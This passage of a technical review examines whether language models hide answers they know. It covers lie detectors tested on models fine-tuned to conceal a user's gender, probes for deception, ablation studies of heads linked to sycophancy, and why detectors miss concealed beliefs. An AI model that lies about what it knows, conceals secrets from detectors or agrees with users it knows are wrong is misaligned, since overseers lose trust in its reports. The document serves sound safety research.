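Cooney and colleagues then tried four detectors on their 13 models. The chain-of-thought judge is another language model that reads the written reasoning and the reply. The Apollo probe reads internal activations and was trained on completions written under honest and deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the point where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?". The last detector checks for a pattern in the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

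The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Chance is 0.50. The prompted column covers lies the original Qwen models told because of their instructions. The trained column pools all the trained types, so it does not show the detectors' accuracy on the gender secret alone.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
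|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A Gender Secret model lies when it denies knowing the user's gender, but it is honest when it denies knowing the user's age. The test is demanding because these two replies can be almost identical, so the detector has to tell them apart by something other than their wording.

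Part of the drop may also come from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each trained detector flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. A detector that also flagged 1% of honest answers here, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, would catch only about 5% of lies. The Apollo probe had an AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, of 0.75. The probe often scored lies above honest answers, but few lies scored high enough to be flagged.

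Cooney and colleagues also gave the original Qwen 3.5 model the gender instructions as a prompt, without fine-tuning, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, but the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.50. These two detectors therefore performed poorly on this kind of denial even before fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe's weaker result on trained models, however, probably reflects the training.

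Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. If a detector finds no lie, that is only weak evidence that the model withheld no answer. Testing for lying also differs from testing for the answer itself. A probe for the user's gender, trained on translations and then used on denials, could find the gender even if a probe for lying found nothing.

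### Only lies that someone can detect

The judge scores 0.82 partly because of how the researchers chose their examples. They kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning shows the belief in 70 of them. If the judge catches 63 of those 70, it appears to catch 90% of lies, but it would miss at least some of the 30 that the researchers discarded.

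Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a deeper circularity. To prove that a model is lying, they first have to show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their collection can therefore include only lies that some method already detects in at least one setting. Smith and colleagues raised a related objection to labels based on written reasoning. Such labels mark deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, so they can't be used to distinguish a general deception detector from one that detects deceptive language.

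But the two methods can use different evidence. Researchers can establish the belief from behaviour in other tasks and then test a detector on the denial alone. When the model denies knowing the user's gender, its reply contains no French endings, so a detector can't rely on them. This approach still leaves out any secret that never affects the model's behaviour.

### Denials of inner experience

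Some researchers suspect that language models suppress a "yes" when they deny having conscious experience. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. They also strengthened or weakened internal features that a separate network had identified as related to deception and roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they weakened the features and 16% when they strengthened them. With control prompts that did not ask for this self-focus, neither change produced such claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that the denials may be the roleplay, but they concede that a model could draw the "yes" from human writing about experience without representing it as a performance. The "yes" would then be a guess about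 how such a text continues rather than a report of a state the model held. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training rewards shape these denials more than any underlying state does, which would make the "no" equally uninformative. Steering a model by changing its internal activity can also produce misleading agreement. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used a different kind of steering and found no general bias towards "yes", but much higher rates of "yes" to absurd questions closely related to the one under study. This research still lacks a counterpart to the French endings, a task in which the model's performance depends on the state it denies having. Berg and colleagues did find more introspective language in answers to paradoxes after the self-focus prompt, but this is also self-description, which the model could have drawn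 from human writing.

### Why a failed search does not prove revision

Researchers who find no sign that a model uses a discarded answer may have chosen the wrong tasks. Cooney and colleagues trained the Gender Secret models from Qwen 3.5 to act on their secret, but even these models did not make the intended assumption on 40% of the new tasks. At that rate, a model with a real secret would fail to show it on all of five independent tasks about 1% of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). Similar tasks are unlikely to be independent, so the risk of missing the secret is probably higher.

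The Gender Secret models also make the search unusually easy, because they were trained to tailor their answers to the user's gender. A model that concealed the secret more thoroughly would not use it anywhere a user could notice. For example, it might write French sentences that avoid gendered endings.

Experiments within a single pass can fail for a different reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may carry out the same behaviour. If a model has information about Canberra at two positions and a researcher changes only one, the output may stay the same because later layers use the other. The researcher can change both together, but must find them first.

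A model can also suppress an answer it doesn't use for anything else. In Rana's experiment, the model would still have avoided "Paris" because of the instruction not to say it, even if no later sentence depended on that answer.

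## Testing what the late components do by removing them

A model can suppress an answer that it never uses for anything else, so in the fourth test researchers remove the late components that overturn the candidate answer. They then rerun a full set of questions, including those the model originally got right, and count how many answers change.

### Answers rescued and answers ruined

Two rates describe the result. The *rescue rate* is the share of wrong outputs that become right after the removal, and the *damage rate* is the share of right outputs that become wrong:

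$$\text{rescue rate} = \frac{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}}{\text{wrong before}}, \qquad \text{damage rate} = \frac{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}}{\text{right before}}$$

In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and removing one head rescues 30 answers and ruins 80.

| | Right after removal | Wrong after removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 720 | 80 | 800 |
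| Wrong before | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Removing the head corrects 30 of the 200 wrong answers, a rescue rate of 15%, and spoils 80 of the 800 right ones, a damage rate of 10%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75% despite the higher rescue rate, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A researcher who reran only the 200 wrong answers would see 30 of them become correct, miss the 80 new mistakes, and could easily conclude that the head suppresses knowledge.

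In real models, removing or weakening late components has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Removing false induction heads from GPT-J improved accuracy after false labels and did little harm after true ones, while weakening the late layers in Deng's models mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones.

Almost any damage to a model will change a few wrong answers into right ones, so some rescues happen by chance. Researchers can estimate how many by removing randomly chosen heads that write equally large vectors. If that rescues 24 of the same 200 answers, only about six of the 30 rescues from removing the suspected head can be attributed to that head in particular.

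It also matters which errors the removal rescues. Suppose the right answer passed the checks for presence on 50 of the 200 errors. If 24 of the 30 rescues are among those 50, the rescue rate is 48% where the answer was present and 4% where it was not, so the removal mainly rescues answers that were already present in the middle layers. If only seven or eight of the rescues are among the 50, the removal works no better where the answer was present than where it was absent.

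Even a rescue of the first kind may only undo a bad revision, but suppression is the better explanation if the rescues occur mainly under pressure.

### A repair that raises any word it is given

Researchers can cancel only the part of a component's output that lowers a chosen answer, instead of removing the whole component. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) did this in *CoRect* for systems that look up a document before answering. Such a system can go wrong when the document contradicts what the model learned in training and the model answers from its training instead.

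Ma and colleagues took 500 questions where a document's answer conflicted with the model's memorised one, and decoded every layer with the logit lens. In 282 of them, the document's answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. In 128 of those, it lost the lead only at the last layer. They call this "parametric suppression" and attribute it to late MLPs that overwrite the document's answer with memorised facts. They grant that some of the changes in rank may be legitimate reasoning. Without a shuffled comparison, it is also unclear how many of the 282 occurred by chance.

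The repair starts by choosing a target word. The method runs the model with and without the question and document, and looks for a word that becomes much more likely with them and that the last layer attends to in the document. It then examines the output $u_{\ell}$ of each MLP. The MLP's direct contribution to the target's logit is $w^{\top} u_{\ell}$, where $w$ is the target's row in the unembedding matrix. Wherever this contribution is negative, the method adds a vector that cancels it:

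$$\phi_{\ell} = -\frac{w^{\top} u_{\ell}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The total change in the target's logit is then

$$\Delta z = \sum_{\ell:\; w^{\top} u_{\ell} < 0} w^{\top} \phi_{\ell} = -\sum_{\ell:\; w^{\top} u_{\ell} < 0} w^{\top} u_{\ell} > 0$$

Every term in the last sum is negative, so subtracting the sum raises the logit whenever any MLP was lowering it. Ma and colleagues call this increase "geometrically guaranteed". The next table shows the same repair for two words, using invented contributions from three MLPs.

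| MLP | "Canberra" | "teapot" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Layer 25 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Layer 30 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Change after cancelling the negatives | +2.5 | +1.7 |

The logit for "teapot" rises even though the model never considered it as Australia's capital, so a higher logit for "Canberra" after this repair isn't evidence that the model knew the answer. The guarantee is not quite exact, because it leaves out the final normalisation and depends on later layers passing each change on unaltered.

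A fairer test would also apply the repair to a plausible wrong answer, such as "Melbourne", and compare how often each word becomes the output. Doubling the correction, which turns each negative contribution into an equally large positive one, led to lower accuracy than exact cancellation on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

On NQ-Swap, a set of 4,000 questions with deliberate conflicts, the repair raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.5% to 80.2%. That net gain of about 384 correct answers could mean that the repair fixed 384 wrong answers and broke no right ones, or that it fixed 784 and broke 400.

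NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in each document with a plausible alternative and counts the alternative as correct. The late MLPs that the repair counteracts may therefore have been supplying the true answer. The higher score is a success for a system that is supposed to follow its documents, but it doesn't suggest that the repair uncovered hidden knowledge. The repair may instead have helped a false answer replace a true one that the model knew.

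### When lowering an answer is useful

Lowering the right answer's probability can be part of making good predictions. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", to GPT-2 small. The capital's probability rose in the later layers and then dropped sharply in the last two. They traced part of the drop to the final layer, where the attention heads add very common tokens, such as "and" and "a", and the MLP moves the state towards a frequency-weighted average of all tokens. Undoing both steps raised the average probability of the right capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

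That looks like the release of a suppressed answer, but Lv and colleagues interpret the final layer as a guard against overconfidence, and reported it in all the models they studied, up to Llama 2 7B. During training, a model that gives the true next word a probability $p$ pays a penalty of $-\ln p$, which becomes very large when $p$ is small. Suppose its leading guess is right 60% of the time, and count all other words as a single alternative. If the model always gives the guess a probability of 95%, its average penalty is

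$$-0.6 \ln 0.95 - 0.4 \ln 0.05 \approx 1.23$$

If the model lowers the probability of its leading guess to 60%, the average penalty is about 0.67. It does better on average by lowering that probability every time, including when the guess is right. The 60% figure is also better calibrated, because it matches how often the guess is correct.

In GPT-2 small, the drop affected the country's name as well as the capital, so it was not specific to the right answer. Undoing it would probably also raise the probability of confident mistakes, which would not show up in an average over correct capitals.

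*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a more selective mechanism in the same model. One attention head in the eleventh of its twelve layers lowers a token's score when earlier components predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. Earlier heads often promote a word by copying it, and counteracting this improves the model's calibration. The mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect. If a prompt mentions Canberra and earlier heads copy the name forward, a head like this will lower the score of "Canberra" even when it is the right answer. That is closer to revision than to suppression, because the head counteracts weak evidence for the answer.

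Researchers can also track how such a head develops. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models at different stages of training, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models gave the repeated name a higher probability. At its worst point, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Some heads were already copying "John" to the end of the sentence, while the head that later suppresses it was almost inactive.

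To test what that later head contributes, they took its weights from the fully trained model and put them into the early one, leaving everything else unchanged. In the 410M model, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one went from −0.70 to 1.88, and full training brings it to 3.09. One head therefore closed 67.9% of the gap:

$$\frac{1.88 - (-0.70)}{3.09 - (-0.70)} \approx 0.68$$

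The figures were 35.3% for the 160M model and 40.5% for the 1B model. Transplanting the weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7%. Multiplying the early head's own output by sixteen left the models below chance, so training had changed what the head computed, not just how strong its output was.

This head helps the trained model answer correctly, even though a researcher who decoded "John" partway through the model would then find the head lowering it. Removing the head does harm, but counting the answers that become wrong can miss most of it. In the trained 1B model, replacing the head's output with its average cut the logit difference from 3.23 to 1.63, but the model still chose the right name 99% of the time. In the 160M model, the difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13 and accuracy dropped to 78%. Changes in the logit difference are therefore worth reporting alongside the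 two rates.

If researchers replace a head's output with one from another prompt, the replacement may bring in a name from that prompt as an answer. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin used an average over many names when they removed the harmful copying in the early models. They also compared the right name with a third name that was not in the sentence, since the right name can overtake "John" merely because the score for "John" falls. The right name gained on "John" in all four early models they tested, but it clearly gained on both names in only two of them.

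### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, an April 2026 preprint by Manay Pandey, makes the boldest claim about models failing to give answers they know. It covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and concludes that models register a user's mistake and agree regardless.

Pandey compared two kinds of prompt. In one, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". In the other, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. For each kind, he measured how much each attention head's output changed between the right and wrong versions, then listed the heads that changed most. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were on both lists, when about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, 40 to 87% of the top heads were on both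 lists, with a median of 67%.

The names of these lists imply more than was measured. The "sycophancy" list comes from comparing wrong opinions with right ones, whatever the model replies, and the "lying" list comes from comparing false statements with true ones. The overlap is therefore evidence that the same heads respond to false claims in both settings. A further experiment did involve lying, by instructing seven models to assert a falsehood, and 25 to 74% of the top heads in that experiment were also on the sycophancy list.

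The link with correctness seems real. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't require judging correctness, the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5. A probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in the smallest. This is fairly good evidence that many models register the error, but a model can register that Sydney is the wrong answer without "Canberra" ever becoming a candidate.

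### Silencing heads that work against agreement

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. He concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. Zeroing other heads that wrote equally large vectors had less than a sixth of the effect on the logits, so the effect depended on which heads were removed.

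Silencing the heads made Gemma agree with wrong opinions nearly three times as often, so in the intact model these heads work against agreement. If they had been overriding a known answer, silencing them should have made the model agree less. Of every 100 wrong opinions, Gemma originally resisted 72, and after the silencing it resisted 19. It therefore stopped resisting at least 53 of the 72, a damage rate of at least 74%. The experiment left in place whatever caused the original 28% of agreements.

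Pandey also argues, based partly on a reverse experiment, that the same heads drive agreement. He switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones, starting with those he ranked highest. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B's agreement to its original level, and restoring one raised Phi-4's from 1% to 41%. However, with nearly all the heads off, hardly any information about the question can reach the position where the model answers, so a "yes" may be a default reply that has little to do with the user's opinion.

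The steady accuracy on true-or-false questions is also hard to interpret, because newly correct answers could have offset newly wrong ones. If few answers changed, the heads that respond to false statements are not needed for judging them, perhaps because other components provide the same information. It would also help to measure how often the model agrees with users who are right when these heads are silenced. If that rate also rose sharply, the heads may push the model towards "no" in general rather than respond to errors.

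In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 100% to 39%, as it should if an override had been removed. But Qwen's accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so there is little sign that it could distinguish false claims from true ones. A model that always answers "yes" could do so less often simply because it was damaged. If silencing the heads released a suppressed correction, the model should still agree with users who are right, so testing its replies to them would largely settle the question here too.

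The result also depended on the method of removal. When Pandey replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, Qwen's agreement stayed at 100%. He says the rate had no room to move, but it could still have fallen, as it did with zeros. The 61-point drop may therefore be partly due to pushing the model outside its normal range.

Pandey gets results like Gemma-2-2B's in larger models when removing the direction associated with wrong opinions from the residual stream. Agreement rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. It rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but updated training. The newer Llama agreed with fewer wrong opinions to begin with (3.5% versus 39%). Pandey takes this to mean that the updated training masked the circuit but left it in place. A simpler explanation is that the newer model relies more on its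 signal that the user is wrong, so removing that signal raises agreement more.

### A mid-layer peak that shrinks with size

To look for an override directly, Pandey used the logit lens on prompts with wrong opinions in three models. He sorted the trials by whether the model agreed or disagreed, averaged the log-odds of the reply at each layer, and subtracted the average for the agreeing trials from the average for the others. He then measured how far this gap exceeded its final value at its highest point:

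$$\text{peak excess} = \frac{\text{peak gap} - \text{final gap}}{\text{final gap}}$$

In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.9, so the peak exceeded the final gap by 127%. The excess was 89% in Mistral-7B and 0% in Llama-3.1-70B, where the gap was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets a mid-layer peak as a sign that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it, and suggests that in larger models the override spreads across many layers.

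The measure seems unsuited to that conclusion. If a model first favours the correct reply and a late override makes it agree, the agreeing trials should resemble the others in the middle layers and diverge from them in later layers. The table illustrates this with invented log-odds, where positive values mean the correct reply is more likely.

| | Middle: disagreed | Middle: agreed | Middle gap | Final: disagreed | Final: agreed | Final gap | Peak excess |
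|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 7 | 0% |
| Wrong from the middle on | 8 | −8 | 16 | 4 | −4 | 8 | 100% |

The model with a late override has no excess, while the model that never favoured the right answer in its agreeing trials has a large one. An excess of 127% in Gemma-2-2B or 0% in Llama-3.1-70B therefore doesn't show whether the model knew the answer and then overrode it. The curve for the agreeing trials alone would be much more informative, because an override would make it favour the right answer at first and the wrong one later. The two models that Wang and colleagues examined never strongly favoured the right answer once the user had stated a wrong opinion.

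Even if the peak did mark an override, its absence from the largest of the three models would weaken the general claim. The peak could be missing there because the override is spread over many layers or because there is no override. The models also come from three different companies, so size may not be the reason they differ.

### When removal brings nothing back

A suppressed answer can also stay hidden after researchers remove a component that was lowering it. The simplest reason is redundancy, where several components lower the same answer. Suppose "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 4.0 logits, and two late heads each add 3.0 to that lead. Removing either head leaves "Sydney" ahead by 1.0, so neither head appears to be hiding "Canberra" when tested alone. Removing both puts "Canberra" ahead by 2.0.

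Redundancy may explain why removing heads from Llama-3.1-70B had no clear effect. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the model's 57 shared heads with averages, agreement with wrong opinions rose by 3.5 points, which he could not distinguish from the effect of replacing random heads. The 57 heads are about 1% of the model's 5,120, and he suggests that other heads compensated for their loss. Removing the whole direction, regardless of which components had written it, raised agreement by 10.5 points, as would be expected if the heads were redundant. But the uncertainty interval for the first result, −10 to +17 points, includes 10.5, so the two effects may not differ.

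In *self-repair*, later components change what they do when an earlier one is removed. *Copy Suppression* explains how this can happen. Suppose a copying head adds 5.0 to the logit of "John" and a suppressing head then subtracts 3.0. Without the copying head, the suppressing head has nothing to lower, so the logit falls by only 2.0 and the researcher measures less than half of the copying head's effect. In one narrow task, copy suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

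Repair by later components could also hide a suppressed answer. Suppose one head lowers the logit of "Canberra" by 4.0, and a later component lowers it by an extra 3.0 when that head is removed. Removing the head then raises the logit by only 1.0, and "Sydney" may still have the higher logit. Researchers can check for this by removing the head while holding the later components at their original outputs. This gives the head's direct effect, 4.0. Letting the later components respond gives the total effect, 1.0, and the difference of 3.0 is the repair. Lv and colleagues used this kind of comparison to separate a component's own effect on the output from its effects through other components.

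Redundancy takes more work to rule out, because researchers have to find the components that have the same effect. Llama-3.1-70B has about 13 million possible pairs of heads, and far more groups of three or more. A researcher who keeps removing different groups until the model answers "Canberra" will probably find one that works, whether or not the model was suppressing that answer. As with choosing a layer, it is safer to choose the group using half of the questions, then count rescued and ruined answers on the other half and compare those counts with the results of removing random groups of the same size.
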